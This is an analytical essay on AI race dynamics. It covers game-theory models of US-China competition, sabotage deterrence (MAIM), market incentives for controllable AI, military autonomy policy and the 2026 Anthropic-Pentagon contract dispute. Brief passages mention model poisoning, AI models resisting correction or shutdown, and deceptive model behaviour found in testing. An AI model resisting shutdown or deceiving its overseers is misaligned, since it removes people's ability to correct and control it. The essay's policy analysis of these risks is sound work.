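Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, another name for the stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two payoffs.)

A country in this position does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above 1/9 (about 11%), compared with 1/2 in the earlier stag hunt between two developers. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect verification. But the low threshold depends on how much worse they assume a race would be.

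In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask how bad loss of control would have to be before a state chose to pause. In their model, a safe victory is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. C is the harm that loss of control does to each state. A state that pauses develops AI more slowly but with no risk of losing control, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control.

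If its rival is pausing, a state does at least as well by pausing too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × q − 1

Here q is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, and σ is technological uncertainty. When σ is small, the more capable state almost always wins. A similar formula gives the level of C at which a state would pause even if its rival raced. For two equally capable states (q = 1/2), the formulas give these results:

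| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Both race | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |

When W is 1, defeat is worth 0. A state that thinks losing control is no worse than defeat therefore has a C of 0, and it races. With low uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable only if the drop in value from defeat to loss of control is at least 1.6 times the drop from victory to defeat. If one state is far ahead, it may pause while the weaker state keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it.

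The last row shows that a pause becomes easier when winning matters less. Two proposals from RAND could have this effect, because a country that can survive coming second has less reason to take risks to come first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making AI development more resilient, while Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint.

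Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023. These are good evidence of growing public concern, but weak evidence that any government fears loss of control more than defeat. Rendall and colleagues write that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

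### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that a bid for dominance would invite attack, but they think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence. Each state would expect this and so would have less reason to try.

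The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid attacking because the victim could strike back. But MAIM relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Rivals would begin with covert sabotage and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest fully automated AI research as a line no state should cross. They also want governments to discuss such lines in advance and allow inspections.

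If the threat worked, it would give people more time to verify and correct AI systems. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to delay destabilising projects "for some years" while states build a more reliable arrangement. Even an unsuccessful threat might slow a project, because its developers would have to spend money protecting it.

But some kinds of sabotage could make safety work harder. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists model poisoning, or secretly corrupting a model, as a possible method. A developer that found strange behaviour would then have to work out whether its own training or an enemy had caused it. A state close to success might also rush the last stage to finish before an attack, when its systems most needed checking. And a foreign government's ability to shut a project down by force does not ensure that the project's own staff can shut it down safely.

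Critics doubt that states would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), points out that spies can look for chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. A government could overlook a breakthrough, or take preparations for an ordinary cloud service as a bid for dominance. If each side feared the other was about to strike, both would be under pressure to strike first.

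Sabotage might also achieve too little. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that developers could restart training or return to a version saved before the attack. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China slowed each other's AI projects without stopping them.

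Abecassis also argues that a state could demand inspections by threatening to attack any project that crossed the line, but might need those inspections to know which projects had crossed it. Automated AI research may grow so gradually that no single step justifies an attack, or so quickly that rivals cannot react in time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, under most projections, states would have months or years between the start of fully automated research and superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise limits. For instance, the United States has not said exactly what kind of cyberattack would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack.

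Three RAND researchers, including Mazarr and Mueller, also object, in a passage Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI project as by having rivals destroy it, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage can still slow a determined rival and show how seriously other states take the danger. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a way to gain time, but a weaker reason to expect the threat alone to prevent a race.

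MAIM also requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that better security could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attacks. Governments would then have to risk open war to stop a project. Yet the same security might be needed to keep criminals or terrorists from stealing a dangerous model.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics blame MAIM for dangers that would exist without it, because governments would consider attacking a rival's superintelligence project anyway. If they are right, agreed warnings and inspections are probably better than none. The case for MAIM is weaker if, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, governments would be slow to consider such attacks without MAIM.

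### Whether talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing. Suppose American leaders say that China is racing for dominance, and the United States responds by loosening safety rules and making its research more secret. Chinese leaders may conclude that America wants dominance and start racing to prevent it. The American claim would then be true, but only because the United States had acted on it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggested describing AI development in ways that encourage cooperation.

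Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe the story, while others may be exaggerating the threat. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they can benefit if fear of China leads to lighter regulation. Their claims about China could still be true, but this interest is a reason to check them.

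China's public behaviour gives some support to Ó hÉigeartaigh's view. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. Arnold writes that the main American AI companies have all named AGI or superintelligence as their goal, while leading Chinese ones talk about helping their country lead the world in AI by 2030. Chinese companies also release many open-weight models, which companies seeking a monopoly would be unlikely to do.

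Other evidence points towards a race. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to develop superintelligence, along with more than $53 billion of investment. This shows that at least one large Chinese company aims to build superintelligence, but not that the government wants to use it to dominate other countries. A secret government programme might leave few public signs, and China would have good reason to hide one if it feared sabotage.

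The public evidence is therefore much stronger that China wants to lead in AI than that it is racing for a decisive military advantage. The United States hasn't always acted as if it were in such a race either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell some of its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

Competition for economic leadership can still lead companies to neglect safety. But a government that mistakes this competition for a race to dominate the world may accept much greater risks than necessary.

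### Why a state might race anyway

People who expect a long contest can reject the assumption that superintelligence would bring a sudden, decisive victory. Anthropic's *2028* takes this position, so Katzke and Futerman's argument only partly applies to it. Katzke and Futerman agree that the United States can seek a general lead in technology without racing to build superintelligence. The remaining disagreement is whether the work needed for that lead can stop short of superintelligence. Stopping short becomes harder as AI systems do more of the research.

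Others accept that victory would be decisive but fear a rival's victory more than a shared loss. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and expect that some officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid defeat. People who hold this view reject the premise that losing control would be much worse than losing to a rival.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could rationally race even if it saw a risk of losing control. In their example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If American leaders think the two results would be equally bad, they will go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of China building it to below 10% would reverse the decision. So the argument for restraint depends heavily on whether American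 restraint would make China more likely to hold back.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) argues that it may be too late for restraint once a race is under way. If a catastrophe would harm both countries equally whoever caused it, the size of that harm doesn't affect the choice between deploying a system first and letting a rival do so. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of being safe and costs 10 to deploy. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Deploying first is then worth 40 more on average than letting the rival do so, however severe the catastrophe would be.

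| Cost of a catastrophe to each country | Expected result of deploying first | Expected result if the rival deploys first | Advantage of being first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1,000 | −460 | −500 | 40 |

Being first is better by 40 in both cases, even though the second case is terrible for everyone. Tan therefore expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race. In the simpler games described earlier, by contrast, a frightening incident could make a pause more attractive.

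Tan's result depends on the rival deploying its system if the first country waits. If neither deploys, both get 0, which is much better than −460, and the cost of a catastrophe becomes a good reason to wait. Tan rejects the premise that one country's restraint could lead the other to wait too. By Tan's account, Abraham, Kavner and Moon's RAND study found that cooperation could be stable if the cost of misaligned AI was greater than the advantage of being first. But their model covers the period before a race begins, when both countries can still choose to hold back.

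A government might also race because it thinks superintelligence would be easy to control, contrary to Katzke and Futerman's claim that a system powerful enough to dominate the world would be hard to control. If the government is right, there is much less danger of an accident, but the dangers of war and dictatorship remain. A rival may fear a powerful weapon even more if it expects the weapon to obey its owner.

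A government may race simply because it thinks it would be more careful than its rival. In the example where a catastrophe is valued at −1,000, suppose a country thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance. It now expects −350 from deploying first and still expects −500 if its rival does, so the advantage of being first rises from 40 to 150. The worse it thinks a catastrophe would be, the more it expects to gain by deploying first. If each country believes it is the more careful one, fear of a catastrophe makes both more eager to race.

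Finally, a state may see the dangers but doubt that its rival does. It then rejects the assumption that all the states are rational and well informed. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't always act as single rational players. For example, an American president facing an election may care more about a visible success this year than about a danger several years away.

If a rival's leaders think superintelligence is safe, they may race regardless of what others do, as Karnofsky expects some AI companies to do. Evidence about the danger might change their minds. Rendall and colleagues therefore recommend sharing safety research even without a wider agreement, because no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States similarly shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

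## The argument that competition rewards controllable systems

Competition gives AI developers a reason to keep people in control of their systems if the pressures from buyers, accidents and staff are strong enough. Buyers often want to be able to stop and correct an AI system, and they can switch suppliers if theirs doesn't allow it. An accident can also bring lawsuits and new regulation, and skilled staff may prefer to work for a careful company. People who argue against racing assume instead that a developer gains by being careless about control.

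### Why buyers might insist on control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, with people remaining in charge of it. They think people will stay in charge mainly because of market forces, since "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense".

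On this view, a business gives an AI system important work only after the system has done less important work reliably. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to get paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paper clips, its owner would shut it down at once. A system that took its instructions so literally would fail at simple tasks like this long before anyone trusted it with a factory.

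Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition can eliminate some kinds of control. If a person has to approve every action, the system loses much of its value. The person then starts approving actions without reading them, or the business loses out to a less careful competitor. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer controls that preserve more of the system's value, many of which engineers already use elsewhere. A company can give a system access only to what its task requires, install a circuit breaker that stops it when it passes a safety limit, and design its actions so that people can reverse them.

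### Control as a selling point

Microsoft now promotes control as something its customers need. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, its chief executive, Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat an AI model like a powerful employee who might make mistakes or be working for an attacker. He says an authorised person should always be able to pause or shut down the model, even during a task.

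Nadella's reason is that engineers can trace the behaviour of ordinary software to a particular piece of code but cannot do the same with a model. He tells buyers that a supplier's assurances do not relieve them of responsibility. He therefore argues that the controls should sit outside the model, where it cannot change them. He also says that no important outcome should depend on one model, which would make shutdown more practical because the buyer would have an alternative. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) lists his other principles, including independent audits and telling the people affected when a system fails.

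A month earlier, Microsoft had published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which covers the models it builds itself. Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026) reports that these models would never be allowed to resist correction or shutdown. They would also have to communicate in ways people can understand and treat any breach of the code as a failure. The 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027 onward (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

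Microsoft sells the cloud services and business software in which many of these controls would run, so Nadella's advice suits his company. This fits the market argument that companies will try to make money from their customers' wish for control. But the advice shows what a seller thinks buyers want, and a draft code for future models cannot show what buyers will pay for. Better evidence would be contracts that require a way to stop a system or reverse its actions, lower insurance premiums for systems with a tested shutdown procedure, or customers choosing a less capable model because they could control it better.

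### What happened to self-driving cars

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is the self-driving car industry. They describe Waymo as cautious, say it has the best safety results, and believe that safety contributed to its success. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was due to shut down in 2025. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for lax safety. Tesla has also been aggressive and faces lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor think it is too early to tell how much this will hurt the company.

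Competition alone did not produce this result. Cruise fell behind Waymo partly because regulators took away its licence, which they could do only because the law required one. Four companies are also too few to separate the effect of safety from that of other advantages. Waymo, for example, belongs to Google's parent company, which could afford to wait years for a profit. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* blames faulty software for several crashes between 2021 and 2023, including two involving Cruise cars. It warns that companies in this industry will cut corners without enough regulation and clear standards.

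Waymo has needed outside scrutiny too. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* describes a federal investigation into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta. The company found a software fault and issued a voluntary recall, but Austin officials reported that incidents had continued after an earlier software update. Waymo had good reasons to correct the fault and the ability to do so, but it needed more than one attempt.

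### Liability, insurance and regulation

Lawsuits can make control more valuable to a company. If its system causes damage and staff had no way to stop it, the company may struggle to convince a court that it took reasonable care. An insurer can apply similar pressure before an accident by refusing to cover a system that nobody can shut down. Pressure from insurers works best for losses that are common enough to price and small enough to pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

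The threat of liability may also be weaker than it could be. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Karpf thinks this is better than letting the companies design their own regulation.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim that markets are enough. They write that races to the bottom on safety have been extremely common, and list steamboats, mines, meatpacking, garment factories and early aviation as examples. Customers and workers in these industries could not easily judge how safe a company was, and companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended when inspections, liability and labelling made companies bear more of that cost.

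Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have a similar reason to be careful. If a country lets businesses use unsafe AI, most of the accidents will happen there. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because people living near the power stations bore much of the risk and often opposed them. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their argument, although armed forces also want weapons they can rely on.

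### The race to the top

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks a company can also use competition to raise safety standards, which he calls the "Race to the Top". The company develops good safety practices and shows that they are compatible with commercial success, and its rivals adopt them to avoid losing staff, customers or public approval. He stresses that this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

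Amodei's main example is recruitment. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because they admired a particular practice. He asks each of these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen similar effects among customers and in the media.

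This is plausible, because researchers who can build leading models are scarce and employers compete hard for them. Many of these researchers care about safety, as the July statement on pacing showed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than turning down a job. Recruits also care about pay, computing power and the chance to work on the most capable models, and these can draw them towards a company that moves faster.

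Amodei does not say which practices spread in this way or how often rivals had other reasons to adopt them, so his account is weak evidence of the effect's size. Recruitment should do most to spread practices that candidates can see, such as a published safety framework. It may do little to stop a company from quietly shortening a test, because candidates are unlikely to hear about it.

Amodei also admits that the strategy has a drawback. He thinks a leading company can influence its rivals more strongly, but being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A company that wants to raise standards therefore has a reason to advance the frontier, which leaves everyone less time to verify and correct their systems. In a footnote, he says the strategy still partly works for a company that is not in the lead. He accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", but believes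 that Anthropic's record justifies its approach. This belief is hard to test because nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### How much competition is best

Economists have studied the related question of whether competition makes companies invest more in new technology. In *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues studied publicly traded British companies between 1973 and 1994. They used profit margins to measure competition and patents to measure innovation, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. Innovation was highest at moderate levels of competition and lower where competition was very weak or very strong.

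They explain this by comparing a company's profit before and after an innovation. The table illustrates this comparison with invented profits for an industry of two companies.

| | Weak competition | Strong competition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Profit of each company if they are level | 40 | 10 |
| Profit of a company that is ahead | 60 | 60 |
| Profit of a company that is behind | 0 | 0 |
| What a level company gains by moving ahead | 20 | 50 |
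| What a company that is behind gains by catching up | 40 | 10 |

Strong competition gives evenly matched companies more reason to innovate, because they earn so little until one of them gets ahead. But it gives a company that has fallen behind less reason to catch up. More competition therefore raises innovation when competition is weak, because more industries have evenly matched companies, and lowers it when competition is already strong, because more industries have a leader and a discouraged follower. The pattern may not hold everywhere, since Aamir Rafique Hashmi later found that innovation among American manufacturers fell slightly as competition rose.

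This reasoning applies to safety only when buyers can recognise safety and will pay for it. Two AI companies with equally capable models might then compete to offer better ways to stop or correct them. The leading American companies are only months apart in capability, so they have a strong incentive to stand out. But customers may pay more for extra capability than for extra control, in which case the same incentive would move money away from safety.

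If buyers cannot see a precaution, a company gains no sales by doing it better than its rivals, and strong competition only reduces the profits that could have paid for it. Aghion and colleagues also measured patents, which a company can produce in large numbers without preventing any accidents. Their finding is a good reason to doubt that more competition always makes AI less safe, but it does not show whether the AI industry has too much competition or too little.

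### Which harms a market punishes

The market argument is most convincing when a fault hurts the customer soon after the purchase and the customer knows what caused it. If an agent deletes a company's records, the company will complain and may change supplier. Developers lose less business over other faults, even when those faults do as much damage.

Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on a safeguard that removes a 10% chance of a serious fault. If customers discovered the fault immediately and blamed the developer, it would lose $50 million in sales and compensation. The safeguard would then be worth 10% of $50 million, or $5 million, to the developer. The table shows how that value changes if people may never trace the fault or discover it only years later. It assumes that the developer values money 10% less for each year it has to wait.

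| When people trace the fault to the developer | Value of the safeguard to the developer | Does it pay $2 million? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always, and immediately | $5 million | Yes |
| Immediately, but only in one case out of five | $1 million | No |
| Always, but ten years later | About $1.7 million | No |

Social media companies have faced this weaker kind of pressure, and Narayanan and Kapoor contrast them with self-driving car companies. TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on algorithms that recommend posts, which critics blame for many social problems. Researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms cause, whereas a car crash has an obvious place, time and vehicle, so the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once.

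Business customers can misjudge a product too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors too many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of the cases it detected were ones doctors had already noticed. Hospitals had good reason to want a reliable tool, but they could not see this problem in the test results.

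Some of the harm from AI falls on people who never chose the product and so cannot punish its developer by switching to a competitor. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and public authorities as most responsible for reducing them. The researchers call this gap a form of moral hazard, in which people take more risk because others will bear the consequences.

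Markets also give companies little feedback about rare disasters. A company that skips a precaution against a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year has about a 90% chance of going ten years without that disaster. During that time it may look as safe as its careful rivals and have lower costs. If the disaster is irreversible and large enough, customers never get the chance to reward the more careful companies.

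The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that a new technology normally goes through "an early period of safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Society can recover if the accidents are limited, as it did with steamboats. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that AI could be different, because an agent that controlled almost every consumer device might destroy data on a catastrophic scale. Even if the company responsible then went out of business, that would be little comfort. They propose preventing any company from becoming that powerful and strengthening society's defences in advance.

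### Stopping a product and stopping a training run

Customers have much less influence over a training run than over a product. A bank can refuse to buy an AI agent that its staff cannot interrupt. But it usually doesn't know what the developer is training, and it may benefit if the next model arrives sooner. A developer could therefore give its customers excellent controls over every product while refusing to slow its own research. A customer's ability to stop an agent would not have helped in the Hugging Face incident, which began in one of OpenAI's own tests.

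Microsoft's draft code addresses whether a model resists shutdown. A model that never resists is easier to stop, but somebody still has to decide to stop it. OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some of their work in 2026, but deciding to halt a training run is harder for a company that expects to lose its place in the market by doing so.

Narayanan sees no need for such pauses. He told O'Reilly, a technology publisher, that even self-improving AI systems would probably follow the usual pattern, and that "well-understood market and regulatory interventions" could keep AI safe. He and Kapoor think most of the danger comes from how people use AI, so they want regulators to focus there. They regard a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model as speculative, and they treat deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem that developers can look for during testing and use. They would rather protect computer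 networks and other likely targets than rely on stopping AI development.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges that many people who accept its view of the economy reject this part of the argument. The disagreement is mainly about whether a model could do irreversible harm before anyone sells it. If it could, its developer would need to be willing to stop before any customer had used it.

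Large customers could try to gain more influence over training through their contracts. A bank might demand the right to end its contract without penalty if its supplier continued a training run after a serious warning sign. But the bank would have to find out about the warning, and the supplier might rather lose one customer than let a rival finish first.

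## Military rivalry and the power to refuse

Armed forces have stronger reasons than most buyers to insist on control over AI, because they may lose their own soldiers, and not only money, if they cannot interrupt their weapons. But military competition also makes control risky, because an enemy that decides faster may destroy them before anyone approves a response. In the United States, this tension led to a public dispute in 2026, when the defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that its AI suppliers accept any lawful use of their models, and Anthropic refused.

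### Why commanders hand over decisions

Speed is the oldest reason to let weapons fire without a person approving each shot. If a ship's radar detects a missile 30 kilometres away, the missile arrives in 100 seconds at 300 metres a second, a little under the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 1,000 metres a second. If ten missiles come at once and one officer has to approve each shot, the officer has at most ten seconds per missile at the slower speed and three at the faster, and less once the interceptors' flight time is counted. Decades ago, navies introduced defensive guns and missiles that a crew can switch to automatic to deal with this problem.

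Jamming is another reason to delegate decisions to weapons. A remote operator can approve or refuse a strike only while the radio link works, so an enemy that jams the link can disable every drone that waits for permission. According to an article in War on the Rocks, autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because US forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones with software that follows a target after the link fails. But jamming does not always force an army to delegate. Both sides have also flown drones on long fibre-optic cables, which radio jammers cannot affect and which leave a pilot in control.

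Commanders may also fear that the enemy has already let its weapons attack without human approval. A drone that waits for a person's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and technicians can turn one into the other by changing its software. A commander who wrongly assumes that the enemy's drones still wait for approval may lose a battle, while one who wrongly assumes that they don't gives up some control unnecessarily. The second mistake looks less serious, so two armies that would both prefer to keep people in charge may both stop doing so.

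### Where a person can say no

Consider a strike on a mobile missile launcher. AI may help at almost every step, and people can refuse at most of them.

| Step | What an AI system may do | What a person can still refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Suggest where to search | A commander rejects the mission or limits its area, duration or kind of target |
| Search | Mark possible launchers in drone video | An analyst rejects the identification |
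| Selection | Rank the targets and match each with a weapon | A targeting officer removes a target or asks for more evidence |
| Approval | Summarise the evidence and estimate the harm to civilians | The commander declines to authorise the strike |
| Flight | Guide the weapon | An operator aborts, if the link works and there is time |
| Impact | | Nobody can refuse any longer |
| Assessment | Compare images and suggest a second strike | The commander declines the second strike |

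Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself, carrying out every step from search to flight. The last certain chance to refuse therefore comes before launch, when the commander approves an attack on any launcher within an area without knowing which one the weapon will find or who will be near it.

Even when people remain at every step, their approvals may not be independent. If three officers each miss one false target in ten and judge independently, only one false target in a thousand gets past all of them. But if the second and third officers rely on the first one's identification, as many as one in ten could get through. Adding another person helps much more if that person has a different source of information.

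### What American policy requires

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, a directive issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The directive also requires rigorous testing of hardware and software. According to the department's summary, a weapon must have proved reliable under realistic conditions, and those who use it must follow the law of war.

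The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a person to approve each attack. A 2018 government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service (2026), calls "appropriate" a flexible term. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed the directive's recognition of human judgment but criticised the revision for leaving ambiguities in place.

Experts disagree about what the wording means in practice. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets it as requiring commanders and operators to keep the ability to understand, intervene in and override a system, which means an operator needs a working way to stop the weapon after launch. The *War on the Rocks* article places the decisive judgment before deployment, when a person authorises the use of force, so a careful decision at that point may be enough. It points out that many conventional weapons also operate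 without continuous human supervision.

The directive also excludes cyber operations, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It therefore seems not to cover software that recommends targets to a human officer, although such software may influence many more strikes than a single autonomous weapon.

Just Security describes an update to the directive as pending and argues for tighter definitions. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft legislation that would require systems to let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But responsibility doesn't ensure control, because a commander can be responsible for an attack that nobody could have stopped.

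The department's AI strategy of January 2026 puts much more weight on speed. In it, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins". In his view, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*). He also ordered officials to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to the department's AI contracts.

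In remarks reported by Air University, Hegseth said that the department's own barriers in areas including testing and evaluation were "now treated as operational risks", and that "we are blowing up these barriers". The directive's testing requirements still apply, but an official who must report every month on how fast AI is being deployed has a new reason to finish the tests quickly.

Hegseth could be right that delay is the greater danger for some systems. If a tool for repairing trucks arrives late, the military loses money and readiness, while an imperfect tool does limited harm. But an imperfect system for selecting targets could easily do more harm than a late one, so a single rule for both gives officials little help in deciding when to wait.

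### What Anthropic and the department demanded

Anthropic willingly supplied the military. According to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026), it signed a contract in July 2025 worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for the Pentagon, as did Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (Axios, 2026) reported that by February 2026, Claude was the only one of these companies' models on the military's classified systems.

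The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Anthropic already allowed military customers to use Claude to conduct offensive cyber operations and analyze foreign intelligence. In autumn 2025, the department asked it to remove all remaining restrictions. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

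Amodei's reasons were partly technical. He told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the department move its work if it wanted a different supplier.

The department held that elected leaders and their officials should decide how to use a lawful military tool. Under Secretary Emil Michael later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time. The delay would be a serious objection to a supplier's veto during a battle, when an officer may have only seconds, but it is a weaker objection to a supplier that says in advance what it will not sell.

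On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said the department had "many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

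The government's response went well beyond ending a contract:

- President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for departments that relied on it.
- Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.
- The department formally designated the company a supply chain risk and ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

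Michael warned in his written justification that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, but Anthropic showed in court that it could not. Once the department has installed one of its models, the company cannot see what users ask, alter the model or shut it down, and it can correct a fault only by training a replacement. The contract banned certain uses, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the ban. Of the powers to refuse, check, shut down and correct, Anthropic therefore had full control only over refusal, and only before it supplied the model.

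### What rival developers accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement for classified work on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. Google followed in April. On 1 May the department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks (DefenseScoop (2026)).

Some of these companies kept some limits. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) names three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit. Google's terms, as quoted by The Next Web, state that its system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Built In's *Google Is Deepening Its AI Ties With the Pentagon* reports that Google cannot veto the government's uses and must adjust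 its safety settings on request.

| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement | Google's reported agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General permission | Most military uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct them where law or policy requires human control | The model should not be used for them without appropriate human oversight |
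| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable laws | The model should not be used for mass surveillance without appropriate human oversight |
| Technical control after supply | None | OpenAI runs the safeguards on its own cloud service | Google adjusts its safeguards when the government asks |

OpenAI argues that its agreement offers better protection than Anthropic's original contract, and its case is reasonable on technical control. OpenAI supplies the model only through the cloud, can update its filters and keeps security-cleared staff involved. If it found a forbidden use, it could in principle intervene, whereas Anthropic might never learn of one.

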